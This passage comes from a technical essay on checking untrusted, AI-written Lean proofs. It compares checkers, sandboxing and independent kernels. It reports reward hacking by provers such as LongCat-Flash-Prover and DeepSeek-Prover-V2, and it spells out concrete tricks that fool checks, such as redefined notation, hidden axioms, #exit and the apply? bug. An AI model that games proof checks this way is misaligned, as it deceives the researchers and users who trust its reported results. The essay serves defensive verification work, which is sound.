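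The most serious limit is that the machine itself may be compromised. If a build runs hostile code with the user's permissions, that code can alter Lean, the reference statement or the checker. Anne Baanen observed in Limperg's thread that a Lean file could replace lean4checker with a program that just prints "Looks good to me". Morrison found the objection a little silly, since a C program could replace a C compiler in the same way. Wieser suggested in response that the checker be kept on a read-only file system. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss imagined malicious code, disguised as a repair to the Lean installation, that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on. According to The Lean Language Reference, no meaningful check is possible once an attacker has compromised the system.

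A judge who looks only at the checker's output may see no sign of such an attack. To look for one, the judge can rebuild the original source in a sandbox on a clean machine and check the result again. If the second verdict differs, the first machine is suspect. A matching verdict is weaker evidence, because the hostile code could also have attacked the second machine if the sandbox was insecure.

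People can run this code without meaning to. NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, has an entry for a flaw in how the kernel handles nested inductive types. According to the entry, an attacker's metaprogram could run when someone builds a project or imports a malicious dependency. Opening a file in an editor also runs its metaprograms, so it is safer to read an untrusted proof in a plain text viewer or a virtual machine. Buzzard marks students' work in a virtual machine for this reason.

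### Building in one place and checking in another

Each of these limits is a reason for the judge to keep the hostile code separate from the program that gives the verdict, and to pass only text between them.

1. Build the submission in a sandbox that has no network access and can write only to its own build directory.
2. Export the stored declarations from the `.olean` files to a text format, still treating those files as hostile.
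3. Outside the sandbox, parse the text into new terms and send them to a kernel that has never loaded the submission's files.
4. In the resulting environment, find the theorem, compare it with the reference statement and list its axioms.

Hostile code can still tamper with the export, but only by changing the text. A correct kernel rejects that text unless it contains a valid proof of the reference statement, in which case it doesn't matter how the proof got there. Carneiro has long argued that people should think of Lean as a "proof compiler", which turns source code into a low-level proof for a separate program to check.

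Several kernel bugs from the summer of 2026 show how much this separation achieves. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a metaprogram get a proof of `False` past the kernel, but only if both ran in the same process, where a metaprogram could already fake a proof by cruder means. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure with comparator. Of the five definite soundness bugs that the Lean Language Reference lists as fixed for version 4.33.0, three, including Hulin's, did not affect comparator users. The other two could still be exploited through an exported proof, so the judge would have needed a second kernel to catch them.

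The procedure is slow compared with an ordinary build. Xin and colleagues timed three checkers on 1,000 requests from their service's users. The median time was 0.97 seconds for their own tool, verify_proof, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for comparator, which failed to finish 62 of the requests within ten minutes. Much of the difference comes from replay, which verify_proof skips. The other two tools also reload the imports for each request. In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey had predicted that replaying a full environment would be unsuitable for an AI training loop.

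Skipping replay didn't change the verdicts in that sample. Comparator and verify_proof agreed on all 938 requests that both could decide, and Xin and colleagues found no ordinary request that verify_proof wrongly accepted. But they designed the tool for users who aren't trying to cheat, and a model may start cheating during training. They acknowledge that someone can deliberately write an unchecked declaration that verify_proof accepts.

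A reward check can avoid most of the added time by running the slow procedure only on proofs that pass a fast one. Rute suggested a similar arrangement, with quick checks first and slower ones where resources allow. In the sample from Xin and colleagues, verify_proof accepted only about 6% of the requests, so the slow check would have had to run only on those. The share will be higher for a stronger model or easier problems. The fast check runs hostile code too, so each submission needs its own sandboxed process, as in Xin and colleagues' service, to keep one request's changes from affecting the next. The training run should also wait for the slow check's result before it gives the reward, because a later rejection doesn't undo an update that has already made a trick more likely.

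## Choosing a checker and reading its verdict

When people say that a proof "passed Lean", they may mean that the file compiled, that a script found no forbidden words in it, or that several independent kernels accepted a proof of a trusted statement. Each check is useful, but a file from an untrusted generator can pass either of the two simpler ones without proving the theorem.

### Compiling the file and reading its source

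Compilation is the weakest check. According to The Lean Language Reference, a build with no errors or warnings gives the same guarantees as the editor's check marks, so it can miss a `sorry` in an imported lemma, a new axiom or an altered statement. A script that tests only whether the build succeeded can also miss a `sorry` in the theorem itself, which produces only a warning.

Compiling a very large proof can require a powerful machine. The Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which the code compiled.

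A judge can also search the source for words such as `sorry`, `axiom`, `native_decide` and `implemented_by`, but this can miss bad proofs because the forbidden word need not appear. The FormalQualBench submission assembled `axiom` from fragments, and the string-slicing proof needed no override.

Word searches also reject good proofs, because they match words in comments and names. A search for `sorry` would reject a finished proof with the comment "this replaces the `sorry` in the first draft", and a search for "axiom" would reject a lemma with that word in its name. Some of the words also have ordinary uses. The documentation for *SafeVerify* suggests that some users may want to scan for `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable`. Lean requires `noncomputable` on definitions for which it can't generate code, including many basic definitions about real numbers. Banning the word makes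 sense for a programming exercise, where the answer has to run, but it would exclude a lot of legitimate mathematics.

Inspecting the syntax tree, as the Meituan team does, avoids the simplest of these errors. Comments are not part of the tree's structure, a keyword is distinct from a name that contains the same letters, and a check can recognise every spelling of `native_decide` if its author has thought of them all. But the tree represents the source before Lean expands macros and elaborates the result. In the full version of the false-axiom example from Xin and colleagues, the file defines a command, `totally_safe_decl`, and a macro turns each use of it into an axiom declaration. A search of the original tree for axiom declarations would miss the axiom, which appears there only as an unfamiliar command.

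The judge could stop this trick by rejecting every file that defines commands, macros or elaborators, but that would also reject many legitimate developments, and it wouldn't stop someone from redefining an operation with an ordinary `def`. A Lean file can also change its own grammar from one command to the next, so parsing the whole file correctly can require running some of its code. Reading the source works well as a quick first filter or for enforcing style rules, but it is poor evidence that a proof is valid.

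### The limits of axiom listing

`#print axioms` examines the elaborated proof, so comments don't affect its result and macros can't hide an axiom. It doesn't examine what the statement means or whether the kernel checked the proof. A file can also forge the command's output, so when the author may be hostile, a judge needs an axiom list that a separate process computes after replay.

Before version 4.23.0, the code that collects the axioms missed axioms that other axioms referred to, so the list for a `native_decide` proof could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.23.0* (2025) records the fix.

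A judge who allowed only the standard axioms would still have rejected these proofs, because their axiom lists included `ofReduceBool`, but one who looked only for `trustCompiler` could have accepted them. `trustCompiler` reliably indicates an ordinary `native_decide` proof only in versions 4.23 to 4.28, because version 4.29 gave native axioms new names.

A judge should also check that every axiom in the list is acceptable, rather than require the list to match an earlier one exactly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website with 26 Lean files behind its mathematical claims, gives a one-line theorem about even remainders. Lean 4.35.0 reports that it depends on `propext` and `Quot.sound`. Lean 4.36.0 adds `Classical.choice`, although the file is unchanged, because it finds a different library proof that `==` on natural numbers agrees with `=`, and that proof uses the axiom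 of choice. The axiom lists of eight theorems on the site changed in this way.

### verify_proof and SafeVerify

Three tools also compare the submission with a reference statement. The fastest is Axiom Math's verify_proof, part of its AXLE service. It takes the submission and a file of formal statements, and rejects any declaration that contains `sorry`, uses a nonstandard axiom, has the wrong type or is marked `unsafe`. Each request runs in its own sandboxed process, which can't use the network or write files.

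Because verify_proof skips replay, it can accept declarations the kernel hasn't checked. Xin and colleagues demonstrate this with a lean4checker test that uses a metaprogram to add a "theorem" of type `False` with kernel checking turned off. They recommend a stricter checker for code from adversarial or external sources, which seems right for any model rewarded based on the check's result.

SafeVerify closes most of that gap by replaying the submission. Its inputs are two compiled files, and it works as follows.

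1. The judge compiles the reference file, called the target, and the submission into `.olean` files. SafeVerify doesn't supervise this step, so the judge has to supply the sandbox.
2. SafeVerify sends the declarations in each file through the kernel again, but not those in their imports.
3. For each declaration in the target, it looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind (such as theorem or definition) and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
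4. It collects the axioms behind the submission's definitions and theorems, and permits only the standard three.
5. It rejects `unsafe` definitions and, with the flag `--disallow-partial`, `partial` ones.

An exit code of 0 means the submission passed. Otherwise the tool prints the declaration's name and the problem, for example `theorem type mismatch`. The `--verbose` flag prints the expected and actual types.

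Some rejections are unrelated to the theorem. Because step 4 covers the whole file, an abandoned lemma with a `sorry` can fail a submission whose main proof never uses it. Xin and colleagues found another cause when they compared SafeVerify with verify_proof on 999 requests. The tools disagreed on seven, all because of private helper declarations. Lean includes the file's module name in the internal name of a private declaration, so the same helper had different names in the target and the submission, and SafeVerify reported it as missing. Comparator and verify_proof accepted all seven. A judge can avoid the naming problem by keeping private declarations out of the reference file.

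### Comparator, step by step

Comparator is the strictest of the three. In Rute's thread about who uses it, Henrik Böving posted a minimal example whose theorem is that Q follows from P and "P implies Q".

```lean
-- Challenge.lean, written by the judge
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry

-- Solution.lean, written by the solver
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
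```

A short configuration file for comparator lists the challenge file, the solution file, the theorems to check (here only `mp`) and the permitted axioms (here the standard three).

If the solver also has to supply a definition, the judge lists its name under `definition_names`. The documentation for *Comparator* then describes these steps.

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system but, apart from device files, can write only to the project's build directory.
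2. In a second sandbox without access to write to that directory, a program called lean4export turns the compiled challenge into text.
3. Comparator repeats both steps for the solution.
4. It compares the theorem statements in the two exports, along with every declaration that the statements use.
5. It confirms that the proofs of the named theorems use only permitted axioms.
6. It sends the solution's declarations to the kernel, and to any other kernels that the judge has turned on.

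Step 4 also covers some declarations that the statement may never mention. In Rute's thread on the new verifier, Joseph Myers asked about a submission that includes its own version of Lean's prelude, the file that defines basics such as the natural numbers. The kernel has built-in shortcuts for some of these definitions, so changing one could be dangerous even in a proof about something else. In October 2025, Böving considered this an unlikely attack. According to its current documentation, Comparator always compares the definitions that have special meaning to the kernel, and both files must import the standard prelude.

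Boris Alexeev was puzzled by comparator's rule against compiling the solution beforehand, because people who develop a proof with AI compile drafts of it for weeks. Jason Rute replied that the solver can compile as often as necessary, provided the challenge is stored somewhere safe, such as an online repository. For the purest check, the judge then brings the challenge and solution together on a fresh machine. In December 2025, Rute thought comparator was still the best available check even when someone ignores the rule, since the attack the rule prevents was probably beyond the AI systems of the time. A judge with a fresh machine available has little reason to rely on that assumption now.

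A successful run ends with "Your solution is okay!", as in the sample output on Axiom Math's page about *Comparator*. The output also includes messages from building the solution, and a metaprogram can print any text during the build, including this message. A script should therefore check the exit code instead of searching the output for the message.

A run can fail even when the proof is correct. When James Hanson first tried comparator, it stopped with an "incompatible header" error for the challenge's own compiled file. Böving suggested that lean4export had to come from the same version of Lean, and after some trouble Hanson got it working with an older version. Like this error, a timeout doesn't show that the proof is wrong. A training pipeline should withhold the reward in such cases but record them separately from rejected proofs, or a broken installation will look like a model that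 can't prove anything.

### What each check catches

The table rates each check on its own. Where a check uses a list of permitted axioms, the ratings assume that the judge allows only the three standard ones. The last ratings column covers code that alters files or the checker during the build. Most ratings come directly from the named sources, and the rest follow from what each check examines.

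| Check | Native evaluation | Code overrides | Redefined notation | Unchecked declarations | Custom axioms | Code run during the build | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | Xin and colleagues |
| Word search or syntax tree | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | *SafeVerify*, Xin and colleagues |
| Axiom list | caught | partly | missed | missed | caught | missed | The Lean Language Reference |
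| Replay | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | The Lean Language Reference |
| verify_proof | caught | partly | caught | missed | caught | partly | Xin and colleagues |
| SafeVerify | caught | partly | caught | partly | caught | missed | *SafeVerify* |
| Comparator | caught | partly | caught | caught | caught | caught | *Comparator* |

No tool fully covers code overrides. Proving a false theorem by exploiting an override requires a native axiom, which every tool with an axiom list rejects, but none of these tools reports the override itself. If the submission is a program with a proof of correctness, the proof can be valid for the definition in the logic while the compiled program runs the replacement. Anyone who plans to run the code needs a separate check for overrides.

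Two submissions show how the ratings work. The first is `bigSum`, the honest `native_decide` proof that the numbers from 0 to 1000 add up to 500,500, and it compiles. A search for `native_decide` rejects it, but would accept the same proof written with `decide +native`. `#print axioms` lists an axiom with `_native` in its name, so a judge who permits only the three standard axioms rejects the theorem. In current versions, replay accepts the proof because the kernel treats the computed equation as an ordinary axiom. verify_proof, SafeVerify and comparator reject it because of that axiom.

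These rejections mean that the proof assumes something the judge didn't agree to, not that the sum is wrong. The author can often repair the proof. AXLE has a tool that tries to replace `native_decide` with another tactic, and SafeVerify's documentation recommends a similar tool. The judge could instead add the native axiom to comparator's permitted list, but comparator would then accept the equation without proof. Böving warned in Rute's thread that `native_decide` "will be as exploitable as ever" if the judge allows its axioms.

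The second submission, slightly shortened here, comes from Xin and colleagues. The task was to prove the false statement that the square root of 4 is 4.

```lean
namespace hack
def sqrt (r : ℝ) := r
end hack
open hack
theorem impossible : sqrt 4 = 4 := by rfl
```

The file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its argument unchanged, and then opens the namespace so that the short name refers to it. The file compiles. A word search finds nothing suspicious, since `namespace`, `def` and `open` are among the most common words in Lean, and the syntax tree is just as ordinary. The axiom list contains only the standard three, and replay succeeds because the proof of `hack.sqrt 4 = 4` is valid. The submission fails only when a tool compares it with the reference. verify_proof reports a mismatch between the expected `√4 = 4` and the submitted `hack.sqrt 4 = 4`, and SafeVerify and comparator reject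 the file for the same reason.

So a judge who relies on the axiom list and replay would reject the honest proof and accept the dishonest one.

### Why one kernel may not be enough

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main external checker, accepted it.

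De Moura's postmortem traces this to how the kernel checks nested data types. A data type in Lean is nested if it stores copies of itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a type, the kernel first builds an auxiliary version without the nesting. If the containing type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the auxiliary version omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked the value given for it. Lean's elaborator would have caught a bad value, so the exploit used a metaprogram to send the declaration directly to the kernel.

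Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When a term extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof placed such a term in the position that Lean's kernel skipped. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

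Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Comparator did not protect against the bug, because the invalid declaration remained intact after export to text. The Lean Language Reference therefore advised people who deal with malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was more sceptical of independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared it to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Independent checking requires Lean to store complete proofs, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

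Stronger evidence for using a second, independent checker soon followed. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all the ones the system found. *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, from Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests Lean checkers, documents another case. The official kernel kept a record of terms it had already found equal, and a hash collision could make it accept a comparison that should have failed. Replaying the exported proof in the same kernel repeated the mistake. Kernels that independently worked out the relevant part of the data type rejected the proof.

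These tests show that a second kernel can reject proofs that the first one wrongly accepts, which is what a judge needs from it. However, people built the tests to expose bugs, so they don't show an independent checker stopping an actual attempt to cheat.

A second kernel can still have the same bug as the first. lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug in July because its code for these data types is a port of the original. The Lean Language Reference describes a different bug that nanoda did share. When the official kernel couldn't determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the term as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it. This led to a proof of `False`, which nanoda also accepted. Lean's developers believe lean4lean was unaffected. Each exploit got past two checkers, but for different reasons, which is an argument for using more than two and for choosing ones whose code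 has little in common.

AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, but Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. The submissions on FormalQualBench used a hidden axiom, which any check of the axiom list would catch. For now, checking the statement and the axioms probably matters more in everyday use than adding a fifth kernel. Training could change that, because a kernel exploit would earn reward on every problem.

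### Comparator in late 2026

In July 2026, users had to install comparator separately, along with its sandbox, lean4export and, for an optional second check, nanoda. Comparator has since become part of Lean's own tools. According to the current manual, judges should run `lake comparator`, and always add the flag `--paranoid` when the proof may be malicious. With this flag, several independently written kernels check the proof, and all of them must accept it.

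*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the kernels that come with Lean 4.35.0. Nanoda and lean4lean are the older independent ones. The other two, con-leche and con-ron, have mathematical proofs behind them. Con-leche is written in Lean, with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's source code, but not in the Lean compiler that turns that code into a program. Con-ron addresses this by translating con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way.

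The release also introduced the command `lake check`, which is easy to confuse with comparator. It exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, and its own `--paranoid` flag runs all the kernels plus a build of the official one that stops when it detects corrupted memory. Unlike comparator, it has no challenge file, so it can confirm that the kernels accept a project's theorems but not that those theorems are the ones somebody asked for.

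Using more kernels also gives a valid proof more ways to fail. In Lean Kernel Arena results from late November 2026, lean4lean wrongly rejected several of the 150 valid proofs, and con-leche and con-ron declined to judge six. If one kernel in paranoid mode disagrees with the others, someone should find out why before calling the submission a fraud. De Moura asks users to report such cases. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 and declined to judge the other three. These high scores are reassuring but limited evidence, since the tests include bugs that developers have already fixed.

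Size is another obstacle, and the strictest check may not yet be practical for the largest AI-written proofs. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines of source, in about 100 seconds with eight threads. But de Moura says the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels doesn't scale to developments like Anthropic's 13 million lines, and one recent project has more than 50 million.

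A report that a proof "passed comparator" should give the version of Lean, the kernels, the permitted axioms and the names of the theorems. The names matter because the checked theorem may not be the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and the Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A clean verdict on that code would be correct but would not cover the conjecture.

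For similar reasons, Niels Voss asked in Rute's thread that any faster version of comparator have a different name. Otherwise people would say that comparator had checked a proof when only the weaker tool had.

### What remains trusted after the strictest check

The Lean Language Reference lists the assumptions that remain after a successful run of comparator. Lean's logic must be sound. Con-leche's consistency proof strongly supports this, though Lean's official kernel checked that proof. There must also be no bug, or combination of bugs, that affects all the kernels at once. Finally, comparator's own code must be correct, but there isn't much of it to review. Böving said in October 2025 that the central comparison took 176 lines, not counting the safeguards around it.

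The judge has to trust that the sandbox works, and so has to trust the operating system and the hardware too. Comparator's July documentation included a special command for running the tool, because its sandbox had a vulnerability that only a later version of Linux would fix. It also included an instruction not to run comparator from an account with administrator rights. A judge who downloads a precompiled copy of Mathlib to save time also has to trust that it is genuine.

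Finally, the statement in the challenge file has to match what its author meant, and extra kernels can't check that. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement used subtraction on natural numbers, which stops at zero, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. Because 3 + 3 − 20 comes out as 0, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. The online version of comparator reported that all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof, which was correct because the statement as written was true. A person who tried one example would have noticed the problem.

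Some statements are too long for that kind of inspection. The Xena Project blog discusses Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. In November 2026 the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The blogger considered Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it was right.

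## What provers did when a faulty check paid reward

The most detailed record of a prover learning to cheat in Lean comes from the Chinese company Meituan, whose LongCat team trained LongCat-Flash-Prover with reinforcement learning. Around step 80, the share of its training proofs that passed the reward check rose sharply. By step 100, the model produced passing proofs for about 98% of a sample of training problems, but a stricter check rejected most of those proofs.

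### A check that protected only the theorem

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained to translate problems into Lean, break theorems into lemmas and write complete proofs. At first, a proof earned reward if a Lean server compiled the file without errors or unproved statements and the definition of the target theorem matched the original.

The model could edit everything else in the file, so it could add imports and helper lemmas, but it could also change what the theorem meant or assume something false before the theorem.

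The team became suspicious because the pass rate rose so abruptly. A trick that spread slowly might have looked like ordinary learning.

The team repaired the check by writing a small parser that turns Lean source into a syntax tree. The new check compares the trees of the original problem and the submission and looks for signs of cheating. The team then resumed training from step 80, and the pass rate did not surge again.

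### The nine patterns

The team sorted the model's cheating into nine patterns and illustrated them with problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. In the problem, S is a nonempty set of positive integers such that whenever n is in S, every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ is in S too. The task is to prove that S contains every positive integer.

In this table, the first two columns follow Meituan's descriptions, and the last gives a check that exposes the trick.

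| What the file does | Why the "proof" becomes easy | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| replaces the theorem with another of the same name | the new statement is trivial | comparison with the reference statement |
| puts `#exit` before the theorem | Lean never reads the theorem | looking up the theorem after the build |
| adds an axiom or opaque constant | an axiom of type `False` proves anything | the axiom list, for an axiom |
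| defines macros, notation or elaborators | Lean processes the theorem differently or hides an error | comparison and replay |
| uses `unsafe` or `partial` | the "theorem" can cite itself | a check that it is a theorem and not an unsafe definition |
| adds a global variable | the theorem gains a contradictory assumption | comparison with the reference statement |
| redefines a name that the statement uses | powers could all equal 0, for example | comparison with the reference statement |
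| adds a local instance | a familiar symbol gets a new meaning | comparison with the reference statement |
| changes a definition supplied with the problem | replacing 2025 with 15 makes the difference 0 | comparison of the definitions behind the statement |

The local instance takes one line (the comment is an addition):

```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
-- from here on, every natural number "divides" every other
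```

The theorem below this line can keep its original text. S has at least one element n, and every positive integer now "divides" 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, so every positive integer is in S. A checker that compares elaborated statements rejects the file, as it does with Rute's altered `+`.

Two of Meituan's other examples are explicitly hypothetical. The one that changes 2025 to 15 assumes that the problem defines `year`, which the real problem doesn't. The examples are therefore better evidence of the types of tricks the model used than of the exact code it wrote.

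One pattern uses macros, notation and elaborators, and another uses `unsafe` and `partial`. Others use ordinary commands to change the statement's meaning, through variables, redefined names, local instances or altered definitions. None of the nine patterns uses a code override such as `implemented_by`, `extern` or `csimp`.

The team doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so macros could account for most of the cheating or hardly any of it. The original comparison of the target theorem removed only 4 of the 1,003 proofs that compiled in the sample from step 100. If that comparison worked as described, the model rarely replaced the theorem outright, and nearly all the successful cheating was in the surrounding code.

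### What the stricter check rejected

For that sample, the team had two versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The cheating model came from step 100 of the original run, and the repaired model from step 96, after 16 steps with the new check. Each row of the table adds a test to those above it.

| Test | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| the file compiles without unproved statements | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
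| the target theorem matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| the syntax tree passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The cheating model looked better by 29 percentage points under the original reward check but was worse by 21 under the syntax-tree test. That test rejected 713 (71%) of the model's 999 proofs that the original check had accepted. The remaining 286 don't show how many theorems the model could have proved without cheating, because it may have used a trick even where it could have found a real proof.

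The new test also rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs, or 29%. One explanation is that the model was still cheating. The team had resumed training from a version that already cheated, and 16 steps may not have been enough to stop this. The training method, a variant of GRPO, could also have preserved the cheating on hard theorems, because it does nothing to discourage cheating when every attempt in a group fails.

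The other explanation is that the test rejects valid proofs. Honest authors also define notation and declare variables, and a local instance can record that 7 is prime, which some library lemmas require. Opaque constants are also on the list of patterns, although they are harmless by themselves. How many valid proofs the test rejects depends on whether it forbids these features altogether or only some uses of them.

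The published figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. If all 203 rejected proofs were valid, the repaired model's real success rate would be close to 69%, and if none were, it would be at most 49%. One could find out by running the rejected files through SafeVerify or comparator, since any file that passed would be a false rejection. The 499 accepted proofs are worth checking the same way, because macros can hide a cheat from the syntax tree.

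Some false rejections are probably acceptable in training, and the model trained with the stricter test still became a strong prover, solving 41.5% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, with tree search. During that search, the team also instructs the model never to introduce false lemmas or custom axioms. Such an instruction may help, but it can't replace a check, because it doesn't change which proofs earn reward.

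### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the `apply?` bug

A prover can get an invalid proof accepted without macros, axioms or altered definitions. In 2025 DeepSeek released two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pass-or-fail reward based on whether Lean accepted the proof. Each training round used 256 problems, with 32 attempts at each.

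On PutnamBench, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one had not, which raised their combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which are library items about the sizes of sets. The large model's proofs did not use them. Ren and colleagues presented their use as a skill that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

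Their own results gave a reason for suspicion. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned in words first. On two other benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet, it did better with reasoning.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how some of these proofs got through. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might help prove the current goal. In these proofs it didn't prove the goal, but filled the gap with a hidden `sorry` and logged no error. Lean should then have warned that the theorem used `sorry`. But the cardinal functions caused an error involving universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types, and elaboration stopped before Lean added the theorem to the environment. Lean 4.9.0 displayed neither the error nor the warning, so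 the file appeared to compile cleanly.

One of the published examples is a "proof" of a 2005 Putnam problem about an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1. The rows are mutually orthogonal, and the task is to show that any a × b block consisting only of 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. This is the central step, with a comment added:

```lean
have h₃ : a * b ≤ n := by
  calc
    a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
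    _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp [Nat.cast_inj]
-- after the build, looking up the theorem by name finds nothing
```

The first and last steps convert numbers to cardinals and back, and the middle one restates the whole problem and calls `apply?` on it. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three invalid proofs among those DeepSeek claimed, one for MiniF2F and two for PutnamBench. They don't establish how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions were invalid. In May, Rute (2025) expected the MiniF2F score to fall by only one solution, but found the frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` "especially suspicious" and asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its claimed results.

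Training probably rewarded proofs that exploited the bug, although the evidence is indirect. The small model often used the cardinal pattern, while the large one never did. Both had learned from proofs collected earlier in the project, but the small model also had its own stage of reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the small model finding the trick during training and using it more because it was rewarded, but DeepSeek has not published a training curve that shows this.

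It is also unclear whether the model's written reasoning would have revealed the trick. Jason Rute pointed out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen the reasoning behind the invalid proofs, and that the model might have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step. The invalid MiniF2F proof supports this reading. The theorem is that if n non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n, and the proof uses `apply?` where it needs the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. That inequality is true and would be a sensible lemma to use, but the proof never establishes it.

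Going by its documentation, comparator would reject a proof that relies on the `apply?` bug. It looks for each named theorem among the declarations that Lean stored, so it can't accept one that Lean dropped. If Lean did store the theorem, the proof would depend on `sorryAx`, which isn't a permitted axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the bug because it "operated below the tactic layer", but this criticism fits lean4checker on its own better than comparator. Comparator doesn't repair Lean itself, so a reward check that only compiles the file needs a version of Lean with the fix.

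### An audit of plain sampling and tree search

More than a year later, the small DeepSeek model still produced invalid proofs of this kind in other people's experiments. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared two ways of using a prover without further training. In plain sampling, the model writes many independent proofs of a theorem. In the paper's tree search, the model first proposes intermediate steps in ordinary language, then attempts complete proofs based on them. The search favours the steps whose proofs compile most often and those that a language model rates as promising.

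Their ordinary check accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. The table gives the DeepSeek model's results on 659 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
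| plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Invalid proofs exaggerated the benefit of extra attempts. Before the audit, going from 32 to 128 attempts in plain sampling appeared to solve five more problems, but the audited gain was one problem.

Tree search produced more invalid proofs than plain sampling, but it also produced more valid ones. With 128 attempts, the invalid share was nearly the same, at 44% for plain sampling and 43% for tree search. The search could plausibly steer towards steps where the trick works, because it treats every proof that compiles as a success. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference in counts to the search, which seems right given the similar shares, especially since each PutnamBench result comes from a single run.

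The problem was specific to one model and one benchmark. The audit found no `sorryAx` in accepted proofs by two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. It also found none in the DeepSeek model's accepted proofs on MiniF2F or two physics benchmarks. On one of the physics benchmarks, the model's attempts showed signs of the trick on only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model doesn't know enough formal physics to write the surrounding code the trick needs.

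They attribute the invalid proofs to the bug found in DeepSeek's original results, but the failure was not quite the same. In their printed example, the proof tries several tactics in turn and falls back on `apply?`. Lean 4.15.0 then gives this report:

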